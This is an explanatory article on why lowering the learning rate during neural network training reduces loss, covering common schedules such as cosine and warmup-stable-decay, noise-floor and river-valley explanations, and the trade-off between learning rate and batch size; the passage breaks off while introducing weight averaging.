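# Why reducing the learning rate during training helps neural networks

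## What is a learning-rate schedule, and what happens when the rate falls?

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that determine its output. The learning rate, written η, scales each adjustment, and a learning-rate schedule is the rule that sets η at every step of training. Almost all large networks train on schedules in which η climbs to a peak and later falls to a small fraction of that peak, or to zero. As η falls, the network's error drops, often much faster than before. This is a little odd, since one might expect smaller adjustments to slow learning. Researchers have offered several explanations and disagree about which one explains most of the effect.

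### One step of training

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network is. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

The gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. Moving each weight against its gradient lowers the loss, provided the move is small enough. Computing the gradient on all the data would take far too long for a single move, so training uses a batch, a random sample of examples, and puts up with some error. Gradient noise is that error: the difference between the gradient on the batch and the gradient on all the data. The plainest method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where w stands for the weights and g for the batch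 gradient:

w ← w − ηg

Most language models train with Adam, or with its variant AdamW, which also pulls the weights gently towards zero. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v):

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides by the typical size of the gradient, a weight with a gentle slope can move about as far as a weight with a steep one. With β₁ = β₂ = 0 and ε ignored, all that remains of the gradient is its sign:

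w ← w − η sign(g)

This is sign descent, which moves every weight by exactly η. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a simplified stand-in for Adam.

Suppose the loss is x² + 0.1y², using two terms from one of their toy losses, with x = y = 1 at the start and η = 0.1. The loss is 1.1 and the gradient is (2, 0.2). SGD moves the weights to (0.8, 0.98), which reduces the loss to about 0.74. Sign descent moves them to (0.9, 0.9), which reduces it to about 0.89, and Adam's first step would be the same. Suppose instead that an unlucky batch gives the gradient as (1.8, −0.1). Both SGD and sign descent then move y the wrong way, but SGD only moves it from 1 to 1.01, while sign descent takes a full-sized step to 1.1.

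Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as a weight changes. In this example, it is 2 along x and 0.2 along y. The largest curvature, here 2, is called the sharpness.

A skill is a separate ability that contributes its own part to the total loss. Liu and colleagues write the total loss as a sum over skills, each weighted by how often it is needed in the data, so x² can stand for a common skill and 0.1y² for a rarer one.

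Interference occurs when updates for one skill or example slow or undo progress on another. In sign descent, this happens whenever two skills share weights and one has a much larger gradient, because the sum of the two gradients then almost always has the same sign as the larger one.

Forgetting is the loss of a skill the network had learned. It can come from a steady push in a harmful direction or from the slow accumulation of noise. At learning rate η, a steady push takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η to move the weights a given distance, while accumulated noise takes a number proportional to 1/η² (*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, 2026). Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the number of steps for a steady push and quadruples it for noise.

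### The common schedules

Nearly every schedule starts with a warmup, in which the learning rate η rises linearly from zero to its peak, η_max, over perhaps the first couple of thousand steps. Schedules differ in what happens after the warmup. Let p be the fraction of the remaining training that is complete, from 0 to 1, and let α be the final rate as a fraction of the peak, which *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes in its formulas as an adjustable quantity.

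Cosine: η = η_max × [α + (1 − α)(1 + cos πp)/2]

Linear: η = η_max × [1 − (1 − α)p]

Warmup-stable-decay (WSD): η = η_max until p reaches some point c, then η = η_max × [1 − (1 − α)(p − c)/(1 − c)]

The cosine schedule lowers the rate slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again at the end. Its α is usually 0.1, according to *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025). The linear schedule lowers the rate at a constant pace, reaching zero if α = 0. WSD holds the rate at its peak, then lowers it linearly in a short cooldown at the end. With a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, α = 0.1 and a WSD cooldown over the last 20% of training, the cosine and linear rates are both 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through training, while the WSD rate is still at its peak. At the 90% mark, the rate is 0.37 × 10⁻⁴ for cosine, 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ for linear and 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ for WSD.

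Several recent WSD runs replace the straight ramp with a "minus-sqrt" shape, in which η drops by an amount proportional to the square root of the time since the cooldown began. With a cooldown to zero, this shape halves the rate in the first quarter of the ramp.

The idea of shrinking step sizes goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro's *A Stochastic Approximation Method* (1951), which dealt with finding the root of a function from noisy measurements. Their procedure converges if the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first condition lets the steps cover any distance from the starting point, and the second limits the total variance that noise can add. Steps of c/t, where t counts the steps and c is a constant, meet both conditions, while a constant step size meets only the first. Image classifiers of the 2010s used a simpler rule. For AlexNet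 (2012) and ResNet (2015), researchers divided the rate by ten whenever the error stopped improving, and ResNet's error curves fell in a visible staircase pattern. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter introduced the cosine schedule in 2017, and it was later used to train language models. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Meta's first LLaMA used a cosine schedule that lowered the rate from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Shengding Hu and colleagues popularized the WSD schedule in 2024 with a small model called MiniCPM.

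### What current training runs use

WSD caught on largely because developers don't have to fix the length of a run in advance, as they do with cosine. If a cosine run stops early, the rate has not finished falling, and if it is extended, the rate is already low. With WSD, developers can save the model at any point on the plateau and start a cooldown from there. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), Japan's LLM-jp project gives this as its reason for switching to WSD. It also tested the switch on a smaller proxy model. At 100,000 steps, a 20,000-step decay gave a lower loss than cosine. At 500,000 steps, about 2 trillion tokens, long decays beat cosine both on loss and on Japanese and English benchmarks. The length of the decay mattered far more than whether the rate ended at cosine's minimum or at zero.

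NVIDIA used WSD for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *MiniLingua* (2025) also used it, for smaller models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) held the rate constant for most of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve, which is WSD with a differently shaped decay.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), however, kept cosine because its early WSD models did worse on SimpleQA and MMLU, two tests of general knowledge. It took this as a sign of underfitting on the plateau. The peak rate may be part of the problem, since WSD stays at its peak for so long. *IMU-1* (2026) set its plateau at 55% of the best cosine peak after preliminary experiments. In the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), carelessly tuned WSD runs sometimes did worse than tuned cosine runs at equal compute, so the developers swept four model sizes, six learning rates and five token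 budgets to find the right peak for WSD.

The Allen Institute for AI combined two schedules in *Olmo 3* (2025). The learning rate follows a cosine curve during the main run. In a second stage, it restarts at about 2.07 × 10⁻⁴ and falls linearly to zero, and it does the same again when the model trains on long documents. A single linear decay to zero over a whole run is rarer in these reports, but *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) describes one, from step 2,500 to step 380,000.

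| Model | Schedule after warmup | Peak rate | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Pro | constant, then cosine-shaped decay | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Flash | constant, then cosine-shaped decay | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | WSD, decay over last 5 of 20 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | WSD, decay over last 5 of 25 trillion tokens | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
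| *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, XS.2 | WSD, decay over last 30% of steps | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (5 × 10⁻⁶ after later stages) |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | WSD, decay over last 400 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *MiniLingua* | constant, one cut to 5 × 10⁻⁴, then linear over last 10% | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 0 |
| *GLM-4.5* | cosine | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B | cosine, then linear | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, then 0 |
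| *Olmo 3*, 32B | cosine (cut slightly short), then linear | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵, then 0 |
| *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* | linear | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 0 |

The peak learning rates in the table are only roughly comparable, because some of the models use an optimizer called Muon for most of their weights. A given η is equivalent under Muon and AdamW only if the developers rescale Muon's updates to match AdamW's, as DeepSeek did. The ratio of the final rate to the peak is safer to compare, and it ranges from a tenth down to zero.

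### The drop

WSD makes the effect of decay easy to see because it holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, trained a language model of 210 million parameters (weights) for 33,000 steps, holding the rate constant for the first 26,400 and then lowering it to zero. Perplexity stayed relatively high while the rate was constant and fell sharply during the cooldown, the last fifth of training. When they tried cooldowns of different shapes, the perplexity curve closely followed the shape of the learning-rate curve each time. This strongly suggests that part of the loss depends on the current value of η, not just on the amount of training so far.

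The pattern also appears outside language models. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, 2026) compares a language model of 160 million parameters with a convolutional network of 334,000 parameters, trained to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR10 dataset. The language model saw about 3 billion tokens, less than one pass through its data, while the classifier went through its images 50 times. In both, the loss fell modestly on the plateau, then suddenly fell more steeply once decay began. To match a cosine schedule, the classifier needed a cooldown lasting 35% of training, compared with 20% for the language model. Both networks' weights moved much less during the cooldown than on the plateau, so the steep fall in loss came from the smaller movements.

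The best measurement of how much a cooldown helps comes from *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. The researchers trained models of 25 and 85 million parameters with and without a cooldown, in which the learning rate falls to zero over the last 20% of steps. The cooldown lowered the loss by 2.45%, with a 99% confidence interval of ±0.138 percentage points. The gain was nearly the same across batch sizes, learning rates and lengths of training, and the cooldown did not change the best batch size or peak rate. The gain also appeared to hold for models of 3 and 10 billion parameters, though the researchers had to extrapolate the loss without decay for those models.

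A 2.45% cut in loss is what one would get from about 60% more compute, because loss in the same study falls very slowly with scale, roughly as compute to the power −0.05. The change looks larger in perplexity. If a next-token model's loss fell by the same percentage from 3.0, its perplexity would drop from about 20.1 to 18.7.

Reports on full-scale training runs are weaker evidence about the size of the drop, because developers often change other things when decay starts. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, the loss fell when decay began, but the developers switched to a new data mix and doubled the context length at the same time. They state that the loss curve cannot show how much each of the three changes contributed. The *Index SLM Technical Report* describes a "regime of rapid learning" during decay, but the developers had also raised the share of curated data.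 The controlled comparisons avoid this problem and still show the drop.

### Explanations and how to tell them apart

The oldest explanation is that gradient noise keeps the weights scattered around good values. This causes an excess loss, called the noise floor, that shrinks with η. A related explanation is that the same random movements degrade skills the network has already learned, so a lower rate means less forgetting. A third is that the steps are too long. Even a step along the exact gradient overshoots when η is too large, which leaves a step-size floor that reducing the noise cannot remove. Liu and colleagues propose that at a high rate, the jitter of skills already learned uses up part of each update, leaving less for skills still being learned. A high rate may also stop the network from learning certain patterns at all, in which case lowering the rate changes what it learns.

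These can all be true at once, and a falling loss curve alone is consistent with all of them. Three observations help to tell them apart.

One way to investigate why the loss drops when the learning rate falls is to increase the batch size while keeping the rate fixed. A larger batch averages out gradient noise, so if it produces the same drop as decay, noise is the likely cause. A smaller drop suggests that the rest of the effect comes from the shorter steps that decay produces.

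Raising the rate again after decay can also help show why the loss fell. If decay only removed scatter, the loss should climb back to about where it would have been had the plateau continued. If the network learned something during decay that it could not have learned before, some of the improvement should remain.

Finally, one can track individual skills while the rate falls. Less scatter and less forgetting should improve skills the network already had, whereas less competition should speed up progress on skills it had only half learned.

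## How does gradient noise keep the loss high at a constant rate?

At a constant learning rate, the noise in each step pushes the weights slightly away from the minimum, and the next few steps only partly correct the error. The noise floor is the loss at which these two effects balance, and it is easy to calculate for a single weight.

### One weight and a noisy gradient

Let the loss be ½λx², where x is the weight's distance from its best value and λ is the curvature. The true gradient is λx. The batch gradient adds noise σξ, where ξ is a fresh random number at every step, with mean 0 and variance 1. A step of SGD is then

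x ← (1 − ηλ)x − ησξ

Let m be the average of x² over many runs, and m′ its value one step later. The noise is independent of x, so the cross term averages to zero:

m′ = (1 − ηλ)²m + η²σ²

The first term is what remains of the old error, and the second is the new error from noise. Setting m′ = m gives the level at which m settles:

m = ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ))

The excess loss is ½λm, which is close to ησ²/4 when ηλ is small, so it barely depends on the curvature λ. In a steeper direction, the gradient pulls the weight back harder and narrows its scatter, but the same displacement raises the loss more, and these two effects nearly cancel. Curvature does affect how quickly old errors fade, which takes about 1/(ηλ) steps.

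Take λ = σ = 1. At η = 0.1 the floor is about 0.026 and errors fade over some 10 steps. At η = 0.01 the floor is about 0.0025, but errors take some 100 steps to fade. This table gives the expected loss for three ways to spend 100 steps, starting from x = 1, where the loss is 0.5:

| Learning rate | Loss after 20 steps | Loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 throughout | 0.335 | 0.069 |
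| 0.1 for 20 steps, then 0.01 | 0.033 | 0.009 |

A high learning rate moves the weight quickly but imprecisely, and starting with a low rate takes more steps than necessary. At a constant rate of 0.01, the weight takes about 220 steps to reach the loss that the third run reaches in 100.

The approximation ησ²/4 fails when ηλ gets close to 2. With η = 0.1 and λ = 19, the floor is 0.5, about twenty times the approximate value. When ηλ is above 2, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the original error, and the weight diverges. The derivation also assumes that the noise persists at the minimum. If the noise vanished along with the gradient, there would be no floor.

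### The river valley

Real training runs benefit from holding the peak rate for tens of thousands of steps, which a single quadratic doesn't explain. In the example, η = 0.1 brings the weight down to its floor within a few dozen steps, and more steps at that rate bring no further improvement.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains this by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley. The landscape is steep in most directions, like the hillsides, but slopes gently downwards in one direction, like the river. Gradient noise bounces the weights between the hillsides while they drift downstream.

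Formally, the river is a curve along which the gradient points in the direction of least curvature. Every other direction must have much higher curvature, and the river must turn slowly. For their results on SGD, Wen and colleagues also assume that the river is straight, that there is no noise along it, and that the noise has the same variance σ² in every other direction. With d weights, the expected loss is then

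loss ≈ loss of the river at the current position + (d − 1)ησ²/4

The paper gives ησ²/2 for each steep direction, but its proof omits the factor of ½ in the quadratic. The correct value is ησ²/4, as derived above.

The weights' progress downstream depends on the sum of all learning rates used so far, called the run's intrinsic time. A high learning rate therefore speeds up lasting progress but also raises the noise floor. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to momentum, the running average of gradients that Adam also uses. On a very flat, slowly turning river, momentum helps mainly by allowing a larger learning rate.

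The earlier example can show how decay could reveal progress already made if we give it 100 steep directions, each with λ = σ = 1, and add a river whose loss is −0.1y. Two runs start on the river at a loss of 0. At η = 0.1, the river lowers the loss by 0.001 per step, but the noise floor adds 2.63 to the loss. At η = 0.01, the river lowers the loss by 0.0001 per step, and the noise floor adds 0.25.

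After 2,000 steps, the high-rate run looks worse, with a loss of 0.63 against 0.05 for the low-rate run, even though it has gone ten times as far down the river. Lowering its rate to 0.01 for 200 steps brings its loss down to about −1.73, while the low-rate run only gets to 0.03. Only 0.02 of the high-rate run's 2.36 drop comes from further progress down the river, and the rest comes from the noise fading.

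Noise can hide progress in a real training run in the same way. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares runs with and without weight decay, which gently pulls weights towards zero. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, which raises the effective learning rate (the learning rate divided by the size of the weights). This speeds up learning but adds noise. When the cooldown lasted 30% of training, the run with weight decay overtook the other during the cooldown and finished with a lower loss. Its advantage showed only if the cooldown was long enough for the noise to fade.

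### Looking for the valley

Wen and colleagues looked for the valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They trained it at a constant rate and measured the loss along the straight line between the weights at 20 billion tokens and the weights at 25 billion. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the two checkpoints were on opposite hillsides. When they instead decayed the rate from the 20-billion-token checkpoint, the loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the weights after the decay. Belloni and colleagues found the same two profiles in a language model and a small image classifier.

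However, the dip is weaker evidence for a river than it looks, because the loss would also dip between two points that noise had scattered around the bottom of an ordinary bowl.

Wen and colleagues also tested for the river more directly by decaying the learning rate from two points on the same plateau. The loss was much flatter along the line joining the two decayed models than along the line from a plateau model to its decayed version. This fits a steep valley with a flat floor, though the test covers only one two-dimensional slice of an enormous parameter space.

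*AMUSE* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers kept only the part of each update that lay in the few steepest directions. Training could then no longer reduce the loss properly, but it still worked when they kept only the part in the remaining, flatter directions. So most lasting progress seems to happen in flat directions. There are a great many of these, however, whereas Wen and colleagues' main theorems assume a single river.

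### Why language might produce a valley

Wen and colleagues suggest that steep and flat directions come from differences in how predictable tokens are. They illustrate this with a toy language in which each sentence names a city and someone who lives there. In some cities nearly everyone has the same name, while in others the names vary. The model has one adjustable score for each pair of city and name, and converts the scores into probabilities.

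Once the model has learned the right probabilities p, the curvature of a city's loss, summed over all directions, is

1 − Σp²

This is the chance that two residents picked at random have different names. If 90% of residents share one name and 10% share another, the chance is 0.18. If three names have shares of 30%, 40% and 30%, it is 0.66. A city's direction is therefore steeper when its residents' names are more varied and so harder to predict.

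With 1,800 cities of each type and ten possible names, the toy model reproduced the typical WSD loss curve. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned a GPT-2 model on sentences about the cities, once at a constant rate and once with decay. Decay helped more for cities with more varied names (rank correlation 0.388). For the predictable cities, the average loss was higher with decay than without it, even though the total loss was lower. The correlation is moderate and the task is artificial, but if decay made the model better at everything, the loss for predictable cities would not have been higher.

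### Resuming from a decayed model

To continue training after a decay, ordinary WSD goes back to the last checkpoint before the decay. If the river picture is right, this discards useful progress, since the weights keep moving downstream during decay. Wen and colleagues therefore proposed WSD-S, which continues from the decayed model and immediately returns the learning rate to its peak.

They tested WSD-S on four LLaMA-style models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 billion parameters. Each model's learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak three times in one run, with the decays ending at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens. At each of these points, the loss was within 0.006 of that of a separate cosine run of the same length. At equal total compute, WSD-S also did slightly better than ordinary WSD in every comparison except the one with the 0.1-billion model at 25,000 steps.

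WSD-S had a larger lead over repeated cosine schedules. Wen and colleagues trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model for 50 billion tokens, then for another 50 billion. Using WSD-S for both halves gave a loss 0.04 lower than using a cosine schedule for each. When they swapped the schedules for the second half, the models that had started with WSD-S still had a lower loss. They conclude that spending too long at a low learning rate does hidden damage to a model.

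The river valley doesn't really explain such damage, since two models at the same point should continue in the same way. A simpler explanation is that cosine accumulates less intrinsic time than WSD-S at the same peak rate, so the model hasn't gone as far downstream. Cosine's longer decay may hide the shorter distance by removing more noise. Wen and colleagues' sweep of peak rates on another dataset supports this explanation. WSD-S was 0.019 ahead at a peak of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but only 0.001 ahead at 2 × 10⁻³, where both schedules did best.

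### The learning rate as a temperature

*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) models the river valley using ideas from physics. Its toy loss is ½λ(y)x² + c(y), where x is the position across the valley and y is the position along the river. The weights bounce quickly in x while drifting slowly in y.

The noise floor of ησ²/4 per direction does not depend on curvature. Similarly, in a physical system at temperature T, every vibration has an average energy proportional to T, regardless of the stiffness of its spring, which physicists call equipartition. The learning rate therefore acts as a temperature, and reducing it acts as cooling.

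Unlike temperature in this analogy, the learning rate also controls how fast training proceeds. After a sudden cut to a lower rate η, the excess noise fades in proportion to e^(−2λη × steps), so cutting the rate very low very quickly can leave the old noise in place. Both Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues derive schedules for this problem in which the rate falls roughly as 1/t.

Liu and colleagues also worked out the floor for sign descent, their stand-in for Adam. Near the minimum, the sign of a noisy gradient is nearly random, with a slight bias in the right direction. The bias is about √(2/π) × λx/σ, so each step moves x back by η times that amount on average, while the randomness adds a variance of η². Balancing these two effects as before gives an excess loss of √(π/32) × ση ≈ 0.31ση. Curvature cancels again, but the floor is now proportional to σ instead of σ².

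They tested the linear relationship on GPT-2 small. Each run had 2,000 steps of warmup, 7,000 steps at 6 × 10⁻⁴ and a 1,000-step cosine decay to a final rate, η_min, which they varied. Except at very low final rates, the validation loss followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 η_min

Reducing the learning rate from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ along this line lowers the loss by 0.06, or about 2%. However, the loss rose again below about 5 × 10⁻⁵. Liu and colleagues attribute this rise to the rate falling too fast for the noise to fade, and they found that it almost disappeared with decays of at least 3,000 steps.

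The slope of 110 and a measured noise level of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ suggest that the model has about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of its weights. This indirect estimate depends on treating Adam as sign descent and assuming that every steep direction has the same noise.

In their model, noise can also slow progress along the river. If the valley gets narrower downstream, the same scatter in x raises the loss more there, which on average pushes the weights back upstream towards wider parts of the valley. Liu and colleagues call this an entropic force. If η is high enough, the force can stop the weights from moving downstream at all, even though the river slopes down.

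To look for this force, Liu and colleagues trained models at plateau rates of 3, 6 and 12 × 10⁻⁴, then switched them all to a final rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴. Without an entropic force, the final loss should depend only on intrinsic time. The three curves roughly lined up, with slightly lower losses for the smaller plateau rates, which suggests that the valley narrows only a little. The runs were short, though, and they note that the force could matter more later in training.

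### Where real networks differ from the model

Measurements contradict the assumption, shared by Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, that noise is equal in every steep direction. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) finds more noise in steeper directions in small image classifiers. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) derives a noise variance proportional to curvature for kernel regression, a much simpler kind of model. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) finds that the main directions of the gradients in a LLaMA model with 120 million parameters largely cover the directions of highest curvature, which suggests the same alignment there.

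Suppose the noise variance is sλ for some constant s. The floor in each direction is then ηsλ/4, so the steepest directions contribute most of the total. The total is still proportional to η, which is the main prediction. But equipartition no longer holds, so the estimate of 5 million steep directions, which relied on it, doesn't hold either.

The valley also gets sharper as the learning rate falls. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tracked sharpness, rescaled to account for Adam, in GPT-style models trained on a WSD schedule. It stayed at the stability threshold (Adam's equivalent of ηλ = 2) during the plateau, then rose during decay. Belloni and colleagues saw sharpness rise during cooldown in both of their networks, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate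 Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* report the same for other language models.

This is a problem for the simple formula, because directions at the threshold, where 2 − ηλ is close to zero, have a floor well above ησ²/4. The valley also gets steeper as the weights descend, so they are not just sinking to the bottom of the valley they were already in. Belloni and colleagues think smaller steps let the weights follow sharp directions that were inaccessible before. But they also found that the main direction of movement had higher curvature early in the cooldown than late in the plateau, which fits well with the original picture of weights coming down a hillside.

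The WSD loss curve may not require a special loss landscape. Fabian Schaipp and colleagues showed in 2025 that a standard error bound for SGD on convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones) closely resembles the measured curve. The losses of real networks aren't convex, but Belloni and colleagues found that at nearly every checkpoint they sampled, a small step against the gradient would have brought the weights closer to their final values, which makes the match less surprising.

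*ScheduleFree+* (2026) uses the convex theory to argue against the idea of a winding river too complex to analyse. It also reports that linear decay consistently beat WSD when both were tuned for the same training length, so holding the learning rate constant for a long time is not necessarily best when that length is fixed. None of this rules out a noise floor, since the simplest river valley, a quadratic plus a straight slope, is itself convex.

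### Predictions for the three observations

Averaging over B examples divides σ² by B, so the floor for SGD is proportional to η/B. Making the batch four times larger should therefore lower the floor as much as cutting the rate to a quarter, without slowing progress along the river. For sign descent the floor is proportional to η/√B, so matching that cut would take a batch sixteen times larger. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) model Adam as SGD with a fixed rescaling of the gradient, which makes the floor proportional to η/B. They predicted that increasing the batch size would work about as well as decaying the rate, and their experimental results on LLaMA-2 models were consistent with this.

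If the rate goes back up after decay, the noise should return quickly while the progress along the river remains. In the worked example, raising the rate to 0.1 again after the 200 slow steps would bring the loss back up from −1.73 to about 0.61. A run that had stayed at 0.1 would be at 0.43, which is 0.18 lower because the first run made less progress along the river while its rate was low. The WSD-S experiments are consistent with this, but they mostly compare models after a further decay, so they don't show whether the loss returned to the level of a run whose rate was never lowered. A strong entropic force would change the prediction, because lowering the rate would then let the weights move further downstream.

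Decay should sharpen the skills a network already has and slow its progress on those it is still learning by moving along the river. The GPT-2 model fine-tuned on cities behaved like this, improving most on the uncertain names and falling behind on the predictable ones. If a network instead learns a half-learned skill faster when the rate falls, a lower noise floor can't be the reason. Kaichao You and colleagues argued in 2019 that decay does help networks learn more complex patterns.

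## Can weight averaging or larger batches replace decay?

If decay works by reducing gradient noise, other ways of reducing that noise should lower the loss just as much at a high learning rate. Researchers have tried enlarging the batch and averaging the weights over many steps so that random errors cancel. Both can match decay, but only under some conditions.

### Trading learning rate for batch size

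For SGD, the noise floor is proportional to η/B, so doubling the batch should lower it as much as halving the rate. Two steps at rate η/2 on batches of B examples move the weights about as far down the slope as one step at rate η on a batch of 2B, and both add a noise variance of η²σ²/(2B), where σ² is now the variance for a single example. This holds if the steps are small enough that the slope barely changes along the way.

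Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, made this a practical training method. Enlarging the batch instead of cutting the learning rate usually gave the same learning curves on both training and test data. Training took the same number of passes through the data but fewer updates, which saves time when many chips share the work. The method worked for SGD, with and without momentum, and for Adam.

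Adam should need a different increase in batch size to replace the same cut in learning rate, because it divides each gradient by its typical size. When noise dominates the gradient, that size is about σ/√B, so it shrinks as the batch grows. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes normalized SGD, a simplified Adam that divides the whole gradient by its typical length. Each step then has a random part of size η and a useful part proportional to η√B/σ.

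Each time an ordinary schedule would halve the learning rate, their method doubles the batch size and divides the rate by √2. This keeps the useful part of each step the same size while shrinking the random part. In principle, one could instead keep the rate fixed and quadruple the batch, but the useful part would then double each time until the steps overshot. In tests on a 150-million-parameter model, schedules that enlarged the batch this aggressively tended to do worse.

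Meterez and colleagues compared Seesaw with cosine decay at 20 training tokens per parameter. The outcome depended on the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch needs more data to reach the same loss. The table gives batch sizes in sequences of 1,024 tokens.

| Parameters | Starting batch | Critical size (approximate) | Loss with cosine | Loss with Seesaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 256 | 256 | 3.0353 | 3.0346 |
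| 300 million | 512 | 512 | 2.8696 | 2.8700 |
| 600 million | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2.7128 | 2.7132 |
| 300 million | 1,024 | 512 | 2.9369 | 2.9490 |
| 150 million | 1,024 | 256 | 3.1214 | 3.1318 |

At the critical batch size, the two methods' losses differed by less than 0.001, and Seesaw took about 36% fewer steps. Above that size, Seesaw's loss was about 0.01 higher, and the gap widened as the starting batch size grew to 8,192. Keeping the learning rate constant and only enlarging the batch did even worse.

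They explain the failure with a single weight on a quadratic loss. Normalized gradient descent eventually hops back and forth across the minimum, and the size of the hops depends on the learning rate η. A larger batch can't shrink the hops, because they would occur even with the exact gradient.

Li, Bu and Xu (2026), in *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, found a much larger advantage for decay. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model with AdamW on 2.6 billion tokens, using three schedules and three peak learning rates. For each combination, they did a second run with a constant learning rate and increased the batch size so that η/B followed the same path. Decay gave a lower validation loss in all nine comparisons, by between 0.017 and 0.743.

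However, this comparison was biased towards decay. To use the same number of tokens, the runs with growing batches needed a low constant learning rate. For a linear schedule that falls to a tenth of its peak, this rate is 39% of the peak, which makes the sum of all learning rates about 29% lower than in the decayed run. The gaps were largest at low peak rates, where slow progress would hurt most. The comparison also matched η/B, which is the rule for SGD. By Seesaw's rule for Adam, in which the noise depends on η/√B, the run with growing batches ends with about twice as much noise as the decayed run.

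Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why batch size can't fully replace decay. In their error bound for convex losses, each step adds an error proportional to

η²(G² + X/B)

where G bounds the size of the true gradient and X the noise from a single example. A larger batch shrinks only X/B, whereas a lower rate shrinks both terms.

The best time to enlarge the batch seems to be late in training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 0.4 trillion tokens and switched from small to large batches partway through. After the switch, the loss quickly fell to the level of a run that used large batches throughout. In their theory, the effect of noise from earlier gradients fades as training continues, so only the last part of a run needs accurate gradients. Before then, small batches allow more steps on the same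 data, much as WSD's plateau allows faster progress before the cooldown.

In small tests, a constant learning rate with the best batch schedule performed about as well as cosine and WSD. Wang and colleagues also tested late switching on models with up to 1.1 billion parameters and up to 1 trillion training tokens. Late switching beat both a constant batch size and early switching, but these tests compared only batch schedules, so they don't show whether it matches decay at that scale.

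For Adam, the batch increase that matches a given cut in learning rate is also less certain than the Seesaw results suggest. Under the square-root rule, the best learning rate should rise 32-fold as the batch grows from 1 to 1,024 sequences. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports a rise of only about threefold in a 30-million-parameter model. According to *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), the critical batch size, which is the limit on useful batch sizes, also increases during training, most quickly near the start, so a batch that would be inefficient early on may be efficient later.

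### Why averaging cancels noise

The single weight from the previous section follows x ← (1 − ηλ)x − ησξ, where λ is the curvature. Adding up n successive steps and rearranging gives

average of x = −(σ/λ) × (average of ξ) + (first x − last x)/(ηλn)

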